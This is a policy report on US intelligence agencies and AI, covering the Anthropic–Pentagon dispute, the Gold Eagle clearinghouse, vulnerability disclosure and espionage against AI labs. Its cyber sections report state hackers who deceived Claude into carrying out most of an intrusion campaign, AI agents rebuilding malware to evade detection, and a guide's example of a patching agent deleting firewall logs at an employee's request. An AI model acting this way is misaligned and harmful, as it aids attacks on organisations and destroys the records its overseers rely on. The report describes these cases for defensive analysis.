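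The NSA is part of the Defense Department, yet it kept using Anthropic's models. Defense One reported in August that the agency had "gotten carveouts with the company". The article did not make clear whether these were exceptions to the department's ban or to Anthropic's terms. Only an exception to the terms could loosen the company's limits on surveillance.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and referred to existing surveillance laws. After public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on the intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through bought personal data. It also said the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies could not use its services under that contract without a further agreement. In an internal memo, Amodei called the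 safeguards OpenAI had announced "safety theater".

In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the department use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The contract reportedly stated that the models were not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

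As written, OpenAI's added clause covers the bought phone records in the example more directly than Anthropic's general ban on "mass surveillance". But much depends on the word "intentional", because an agency might argue that it meant to watch the diplomat and learned about the Americans only as a result. Under any of these contracts, the company would also struggle to find out what the agency had done on a classified network.

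### Trump's reply in NSPM-11

Trump responded to the dispute in NSPM-11, a White House memorandum. In section 2(c), he tells agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to keep companies from disabling systems the agencies depend on, or altering them without approval. This plainly covers a remote off switch, but it is less clear whether it covers a clause that forbids a use without giving the company any way to prevent it.

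As a penalty, section 3(b) requires the defense secretary, the DNI and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, for purposes such as testing, sharing threat intelligence or urgent operations, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Under such an exception, the NSA could lawfully keep a supplier that the rest of the government had dropped.

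Section 2(d) forbids agencies from using AI to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", censor free speech or embed ideological bias, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It does not settle what should happen when surveillance is lawful only because lawmakers did not foresee it.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, criticised NSPM-11 for giving agencies little guidance on protecting rights. It noted that Trump had revoked President Joe Biden's NSM-25, whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI, required more scrutiny of others and set minimum practices for managing risk. For example, the framework barred agencies from tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. EPIC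 also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the Constitution protects many noncitizens too.

The criticism of the memorandum's text is fair, but Trump also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex, both due by 3 September. These could restore some of the detail. The public will not be able to judge any safeguards that appear only in the annex.

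### Should a company be able to refuse?

The government's case rests on democratic control, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote after the April ruling, in a post quoted by MeriTalk, that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected on practical grounds to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool the armed forces depend on, because commanders then cannot be sure the tool will be available. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the department call the company to ask for exceptions to its limits,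 which would be a poor arrangement in an emergency.

On the other side, ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties organisations, backed Anthropic in the Washington case. When the laws that elected officials act under are out of date and the work is secret, voters may never learn enough to object. A supplier can at least refuse to take part and say so in public. Past surveillance programmes depended on the cooperation of phone and internet companies, so it matters whether a company can refuse without the government trying to ruin it.

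Anthropic had less than a veto, because the department could have changed to another supplier, and Hegseth himself told the company that he had many. One company's refusal does little to prevent surveillance when its competitors accept the work, though it does more to start a public argument. The government's case is strongest against a company that could interfere with a system already in use, and weakest against one that declines in advance to sell for a stated purpose. Trump and Hegseth went far beyond changing suppliers, which makes their measures hard to defend on grounds of democratic control alone.

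### Who oversees the agencies

The limits that AI companies set matter more because public oversight is not strong. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can refuse to approve the procedures for Section 702 and has criticised the FBI for breaking them. It usually hears only from the government, though it can appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side. It does not supervise collection under Executive Order 12333 or agencies' purchases of data.

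Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside departments and agencies, can examine secret files on all these activities. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued. The offices still operate, but an inspector who expects to be fired for an unwelcome report has a reason to hold back.

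The intelligence committees in Congress control budgets and receive classified briefings, but they have few staff for the number of programmes they oversee and depend on the agencies to tell them what to look for. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, apparently misunderstood what the NSA's director had told him about the Mythos test on classified networks. Section 702's expiry dates give Congress more leverage, because the agencies must ask for renewal, but Executive Order 12333 has no expiry date.

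The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, gave Congress a detailed public report on Section 702 in 2023. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025. That left one member, two short of the quorum the board needs to issue a similar report on AI. Even with all its members, its remit might not cover the search for the diplomat's contacts, which concerns espionage rather than terrorism. The inspectors general and the congressional committees would be mainly responsible for reviewing that search, if they learned of it.

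## How do agencies help defend networks against AI-assisted attacks?

The NSA and its partners defend networks against hackers, some of whom now use AI models. The agencies warn organisations about attacks, advise them on running AI safely, and help software makers learn about flaws and fix them. They also decide which flaws to keep secret for their own use.

### State hackers who used Claude

The first detailed public account of a government using an AI model to break into networks came from the model's developer, Anthropic. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

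Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operators had told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results, which slowed them down.

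Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. One called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Another, Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let defenders check their networks for the same intruder. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reported that independent researchers had not found AI agents able to carry out multi-step tasks without human input. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture".

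The complaint about evidence was fair. Without technical traces, outsiders could not check the attribution to China or the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, and a company that sells AI can benefit from stories about how powerful AI is. The doubts about what agents can do now look weaker, because AISI has seen newer models break into simulated company networks unaided.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic linked one case to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records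 from a government technology authority in North Africa.

The Russian group's AI agents also rebuilt its malware whenever a security product recognised it. Defenders used to gain time by learning to detect a tool, because the attacker then had to make a new one by hand. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had already described one of the group's techniques in July 2026, so the evidence comes from more than one company.

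In another case, Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. One of their automated projects found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month. Anthropic called the operation espionage, but two of the operators were undergraduates, and there is less published evidence that a government was behind them than in the Russian case.

Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) highlighted the finding that people often oversaw the attacks instead of carrying them out. None of the hackers used Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable classes, so a well-equipped attacker could probably do more than these cases show.

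Less skilled attackers benefit too. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords. Like most public evidence, the report's examples come from industry reports. This evidence is incomplete because companies can see what people do with their own services, but nobody can watch a hacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers.

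### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws before attackers find them. But if a hundred organisations search the same program, its developers may receive the same report a hundred times, mixed with reports of flaws that do not exist. In section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, Trump ordered the creation of a central "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to coordinate the search for flaws and their repair.

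The order, published in the Federal Register, puts the Treasury secretary in charge of forming the clearinghouse, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse was due by 2 July 2026, and the White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle.

Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to check its systems and finds a flaw in a free program that thousands of organisations run, among them a small water utility. From what officials have said, the report should go through five steps:

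1. **Discovery and reporting.** The bank sends the flaw to VINCE, an online reporting system at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.
2. **Validation.** Gold Eagle's software helps check that the flaw is real and merges duplicate reports.
3. **Ranking.** Automated tools and AI put the most dangerous flaws first and pass them to the CERT Coordination Center, a team at the institute that has handled such reports for decades.
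4. **Repair.** The team privately contacts the volunteers who maintain the program, and they write a patch.
5. **Distribution.** The clearinghouse helps spread the patch and tells operators such as the water utility how urgent it is.

Little is known about how well this works. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix flaws.

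A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found experts worried about money and staff. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that the CERT Coordination Center could not fund enough analysts, without whom reports could wait for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

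The choice of the Treasury also drew criticism. Large banks were among the first users of Anthropic's Mythos model, which partly explains the choice, but researchers and software makers have worked with CISA for years and have no such relationship with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, a security executive, wanted the government to restaff CISA, which Trump had cut heavily, and give it the job. CISA says it helps run Gold Eagle, but it was missing from the White House's AI task force in November. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the task force could struggle to deal with infrastructure operators without CISA.

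Others would prefer no central body. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that researchers and companies already coordinate disclosure well through shared norms, and cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme, as a model. In the summer of 2026, the Linux Foundation, the security firm Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat all started projects to fix flaws or coordinate the response to them. Luta Security adds that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency need to install patches in different orders, so no central ranking can suit all three.

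These objections apply mostly to the early steps. People who find a flaw will usually go straight to the software's maker, and Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thought that users of the newer models had become much better at weeding out false reports themselves. The government can help more with the last steps. If the NSA learned that a foreign group was preparing to attack water utilities, the clearinghouse could move a flaw in the utilities' software up the list without revealing how the NSA knew. A water utility may have no security staff to work out for itself that the flaw is urgent.

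Collecting unrepaired flaws in one place is risky, because a thief who broke into VINCE would get them all at once. Another worry is that the executive order does not forbid the NSA, which takes part in the project, to use what it learns there for spying. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the project's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share their findings. A published rule against using those findings for spying would help build that trust.

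### Advice from the Five Eyes

The agencies also try to persuade organisations to protect themselves. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have issued several joint warnings and guides on AI.

The heads of the five countries' cybersecurity agencies said in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, that AI would improve defence over time but was already making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. The Australian version, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), warns that an organisation's assumptions about risk can now go out of date within months, and recommends that leaders strengthen basic security and expose fewer systems to attack. This advice is old, but February's attack on devices with weak passwords suggests that many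 organisations have yet to follow it.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a longer guide published on 1 May 2026, deals with the AI agents that organisations install themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the NSA, CISA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cybersecurity centres.

One of its examples is an agent that installs security patches on a company's computers and has permission to change almost any file. A dishonest employee asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which destroys the record of who has been entering the network. The employee did not need to hack anything, because the company had given the agent more access than it needed and the agent did not check whether the employee had the authority to order this.

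The guide groups the dangers into five kinds: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected agents, and difficulty in tracing who or what caused an action. It asks organisations to:

- use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and widen their access in stages;
- give each agent its own verified identity and the least access it needs;
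- require a person's approval for high-stakes actions;
- keep logs that the agents cannot alter, and a way to undo what they have done;
- admit only outside tools from an approved list.

In the example, the second and fourth measures would each have saved the logs. They take work, though, and an agent that waits for approval at every step saves its owner less time. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the guide to a reported incident and again told people to keep agents away from sensitive tasks.

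This caution is in tension with other policy. Five weeks after the NSA put its name to the guide, Trump told national security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that AI be "deeply embedded" in cyber defence so that it can detect attacks and repair flaws at machine speed. An agent that does this needs broad access to important systems, and the guide advises against granting such access. The think tank accepts that the best results so far come mostly from pilots and controlled settings. In separate guidance on AI for defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) takes a middle position, saying that AI can help a great deal but that a badly governed system gives attackers a new way in.

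### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

American officials choose between disclosure and secrecy through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

If the NSA finds a flaw in the software of a common office router, the case goes as follows under the charter:

1. **Entry.** The NSA checks that the flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known. If so, it submits the flaw with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it. The submission goes to a secretariat, which the NSA itself runs.
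2. **Notice.** Within one business day the secretariat tells the other agencies, which say whether the flaw affects their interests.
3. **Response.** Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If any object, specialists from the agencies meet within seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. **Decision.** If the disagreement persists, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
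5. **Follow-up.** If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the manufacturer, within seven business days when possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it looks at the case again every year.

A National Security Council official chairs the board. Its members come from the Office of the DNI, the CIA, the White House budget office and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. The Defense Department's delegation includes the NSA and Cyber Command, and the FBI takes part through the Justice Department. Commerce and Homeland Security, which includes CISA, have strong reasons to favour disclosure. The software's makers and users have no seat on the board.

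The charter lists four groups of considerations. The first, defence, covers how widely people use the router, how badly an intruder could hurt them, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether a patch would reach most owners. The second is the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, and whether the agency has another way to get what it wants. The other two are the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. The charter gives no weights, so two boards could decide differently on the same facts. A board can also choose something between disclosing the flaw and keeping it secret, such as telling users how to protect themselves without explaining the flaw.

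The exceptions may matter more than the criteria. A flaw can bypass the usual review if an agreement with a foreign or private partner restricts its disclosure, or if it is part of a sensitive operation. A classified annex contains the details of these categories. The agency reports such a flaw directly to the board's chair, and other members learn only how many such cases each agency has. An agency that buys a hacking tool from a company on condition of secrecy may therefore never have to justify keeping secret the flaw that the tool exploits.

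The US government has published few counts of the flaws it discloses. In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. It did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them. The first public count from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was for 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. The office did not publish how many flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether 39 was most of the total or a small part of it.

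### What happens to a secret flaw if AI can find it too

The risk of keeping the router flaw secret depends heavily on how soon someone else finds it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. They estimated that after a year, others had found and made public about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a stockpile.

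At that rate, an agency that keeps 100 flaws can expect outsiders to find about six within a year and, if the rate stays the same, about 25 within five years. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 per cent, outsiders would find about 50 in the first year and 97 within five. The 50 per cent rate is hypothetical, and nobody has measured it.

The lower figure is also uncertain. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws in browsers and other widely used software had a second discoverer within a year, which would be 15 to 20 of the agency's 100. The two studies examined different software and different kinds of finder. RAND could also count only discoveries that became public, and a foreign agency that finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret.

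Both studies are older than the models that now search for flaws, and there is only indirect evidence of how much those models have changed the rate. CISA built duplicate removal into Gold Eagle, which suggests that officials expect different AI users to report the same flaws. The group in Changsha found its possible zero-days in security and network equipment, which interests every intelligence agency. But a long list of new flaws could also mean that so many remain that two searchers seldom find the same one. A fair test would be to have several models search the same programs separately, then count the flaws that more than one of them found.

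If the rate is close to 50 per cent, the yearly review comes too late, since outsiders would find about half of the flaws before the board looked at them again. The procedure led to 39 disclosures in a year, and the board would struggle to keep up if the NSA's own models began to find hundreds of flaws a month, each with its own deadlines and meetings.

### Keeping some flaws or disclosing nearly all

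Agencies have good reasons to keep some flaws secret. One flaw may be the only way into the network of a foreign missile programme, and disclosing it would end that access without making Russia or China disclose the flaws they hold. Some flaws, such as those in equipment that only a foreign army uses, pose little danger at home. AI might strengthen this case in the long run. If software makers use models to remove the flaws that are easy to find, those that remain will be harder for others to find and more valuable to an agency that knows of one.

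One argument for disclosing nearly all flaws is that far more Americans than foreign targets are likely to use a product such as a popular router, and a flaw in it exposes all of them. Flaws that an agency keeps secret can also leak. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it in April 2017. A month later, North Korean hackers used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across England. The NSA did disclose another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft in January 2020, before any known attack, and publicly took credit for doing so.

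Faster rediscovery strengthens this argument. It makes hostile discovery more likely and shortens the time the agency can expect to use the flaw, because some of the other finders will report it to the manufacturer. The case for disclosing nearly every flaw in widely used software is therefore stronger than it was in 2017, even if the true rediscovery rate is well below 50 per cent. Exceptions make most sense for flaws that serve a specific, current intelligence purpose and are in products few Americans use.

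In July 2026 the NSA joined CISA and British, Dutch and Japanese bodies in issuing guidance on handling reports of flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Such guidance does not bind the Equities Review Board.

### Patching is slower than finding

Disclosing a flaw protects people only once they install a patch. After a warning from the NSA, Microsoft patched the Windows flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, but many hospitals had not installed the patch. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the security company Mandiant said in March 2026 that patches came an average of seven days after exploits.

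A patch can temporarily increase the risk to systems that haven't installed it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. With AI, writing an exploit can then take minutes. A water utility that installs updates once a month may be exposed for weeks to an attack that the patch made possible. Some industrial equipment cannot be patched without stopping the plant, and some has no manufacturer left to write a patch.

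This is more a reason to release patches in manageable numbers and help the slowest users first than to keep flaws secret. The think tank CSIS wants Congress to fund help for small businesses, local utilities and the volunteers who maintain free software. Models can write many of the patches, but someone still has to test that a patch won't stop a water utility's pumps. CISA can order civilian federal departments to install a patch by a set date, but it can only advise water utilities.

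## How do agencies protect AI companies from foreign spies?

American agencies offer frontier AI companies warnings, advice and help with vetting staff, but the companies do most of the protecting themselves. On 8 December 2026, the NSA said that foreign services were targeting the companies' "models, research, and people", as Lotz reported. The public cases support the claims about research and people better than the claim about models, if targeting models means stealing their weights.

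### What a spy could take, and how

The most obvious target is a model's weights, which are easy to carry once copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

Training methods are also worth stealing, because they help with later models too, and they are harder to lock away. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a spy may pick up a valuable piece of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A company may also hold unpublished results, such as a weakness in encryption that its models have found. The questions and documents its customers send in could interest even a spy who doesn't care about AI.

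Spies can break into an AI company's network to steal its technology. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal message forum in early 2023 and taken details of discussions about its technology. OpenAI did not tell the FBI because it believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. Spies can also recruit an employee, get one of their own people hired, or plant a device in the building. Another method, called distillation, is to question the model as an ordinary customer would and train another model on its answers.

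During the Cold War the American government kept much of its most sensitive technology in its own laboratories and military sites. In congressional testimony published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, David Feith argued that counterintelligence must now extend to the private companies that hold such technology.

### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and set out five levels of security. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a company could probably keep out. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy victims. Level 3 should stop cybercrime groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should stop their top-priority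 operations.

To reach level 3, a company has to keep the weights in a few closely monitored places, encrypt them, give few employees access and check what those employees do. RAND meant this level to stop an attack by about ten skilled people with several months and up to $1 million. At level 5, the attacker has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, and may be able to intercept communications or tamper with equipment before delivery. To stop such an attacker, the company needs isolated networks, guarded buildings, specially designed hardware and a strict physical limit on how much data can leave.

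That limit works because weights are so large. A connection of one gigabit a second could carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in a little over two hours. If the hardware let out only one megabyte a second, the theft would take more than 11 days, and someone would have time to notice. But the company cannot set the limit below the rate at which the model sends text to customers, so it is easier to protect a model in development this way than one with millions of users.

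There is no reliable public rating of the companies on RAND's scale. Anthropic gave one of the fuller accounts in May 2025, when it announced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It did not promise to stop either governments that singled it out or the most sophisticated insiders. Those defences were around level 3 at best, though they may have improved since. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

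Level 5 is almost certainly still out of reach. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo called for a national effort to get there, and the first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out only in 2026. Nevo also warned that AI would increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If a criminal group can use a model to do the work of a state hacking agency, a company's security level can fall even if its defences stay the same.

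### Cases involving staff and offices

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows how little technical skill an insider may need. According to prosecutors, Ding began copying confidential documents in May 2022 while secretly involved with two Chinese companies, one of which he founded. He pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he was there. Google did not detect the uploads until December 2023.

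The Justice Department indicted Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage, which carry up to 15 years each, and seven of stealing trade secrets, which carry up to ten years each. Ding took research and designs, not a model's weights. A former CIA officer cited the case to senators in April 2026 as an example of how China gets American technology, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*.

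*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report on espionage against technology companies, published in November 2026. Constantin mentions three recent cases: a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, a Russian charged with stalking employees of the data company Palantir, and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia.

The FBI announced the OpenAI arrest on 13 October. *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (SecurityWeek, 2026) reported that the suspect was a Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI, and that the company had dismissed him. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) described the device as a $14 circuit board wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Such cheap equipment does not suggest that an intelligence service was involved, though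 it does not rule this out, and the charge is not proof of guilt.

The Nvidia scandal involves the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy, according to Lotz, who mentioned no theft of secrets.

These cases explain why companies are nervous, but they are weak evidence of foreign operations against AI models, because two are criminal charges and the other is a suspicion. The lack of a public case about stolen weights is not very reassuring, because a company might not notice such a theft or announce it.

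### The advisory against six Chinese companies

The agencies have published much more about distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains a smaller model to produce similar ones. For a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

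Distillation is common and often legitimate. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told senators that Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling its own larger ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. Their joint advisory described fraudulent accounts, resellers that strip customer details from requests, and "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide where a request comes from. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that when a provider blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another. The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training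 a model left out the cost of the distilled data. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that they linked Moonshot AI to 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

Companies struggle to spot this because each account can look ordinary. In February Anthropic accused three of the six companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic can look for links between its own accounts, but it cannot see what the same operators are doing at OpenAI or Google. The agencies can help by passing information between companies.

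They also suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

The agencies were cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and that distillation was a neutral technique used worldwide. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported.

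Chen and Li complained that the agencies had provided no evidence, but there is evidence of the general practice from other sources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for the story that AsiaOne carried. In a separate review of more than 80 papers and patents, it found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. But published papers cannot confirm the agencies' claims about fraudulent accounts.

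How much distillation has helped China is less clear. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Their view is more convincing, because a developer still needs chips, engineers and a good model of its own to make use of the American models' answers. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without those answers, which only the developers could easily do.

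American companies disagree about the remedy. In July Nvidia published a letter, which Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed, urging policymakers to pursue unlawful copying without restricting distillation in general. A Chinese specialist told Caixin that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, and that this was why American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing.

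### What the agencies can offer

The White House promised in April 2026 to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with AI companies and help them develop defences (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Commentators at Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, welcomed the quick response but were "underwhelmed" by the details. In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

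Trump had by then ordered broader help in section 4(c) of NSPM-11, which the White House published in June. He gave the Defense and Energy departments, the DNI and the NSA's AI Security Center until 3 October to form partnerships with "willing" companies. He listed several kinds of help the agencies could provide but didn't require any of them.

Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign intelligence service wants an AI company's model weights. The NSA could share threat intelligence with the company, such as the network addresses and false identities the service uses. To protect its source, it might have to leave out so much that the warning would be of little use, unless some of the company's staff had security clearances. Hackers from the agency and the company could then attack the company's systems together to find weak points before the foreign service does.

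The agencies could also help vet the employees who handle the weights, and advise on the physical and network security of the data centre. The Energy Department has long guarded nuclear weapons laboratories. Trump suggested joint research on defences that do not exist yet, such as some of the hardware for level 5.

He also offered technical support like that given to defence contractors. The NSA gives them free services that block connections to known malicious websites and look for weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet. These services probably matter more to a small parts maker than to an AI company with a large security team. Information about a foreign intelligence service's plans is more useful to such an AI company, because the company cannot lawfully collect it.

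Trump did not explain what help with vetting would involve. It could mean checking names against secret files, or a full security clearance, in which investigators look into a person's finances, travel and foreign contacts. A name check is quicker, but an applicant who fails one may never learn why and so cannot correct a mistake.

The NSA confirmed in December that it was working with AI companies, but press reports of its statement do not name the companies or describe the help they received. Some companies may be less willing than others to accept help. Anthropic, for example, was fighting the Defense Department in court and had reason to hesitate before letting the department's hackers into its network.

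### What the companies do themselves

Companies have also tightened their own security. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers, scanned employees' fingerprints at certain doors and blocked outside connections unless someone had approved them. By November 2026, according to Constantin, it had also closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separated private meeting rooms from those open to visitors. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

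Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and the FBI. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Before it listed its shares in November, the company warned investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that foreign governments might pressure staff after they joined. Vetting at hiring would not catch an honest employee whom a foreign service later pressured by threatening relatives at home.

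False applicants also target companies well outside the AI industry. Nextgov reported in December 2026 that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs. Many North Koreans who apply for remote work under false names mainly want the salary, which their government takes, but once hired they can also steal data.

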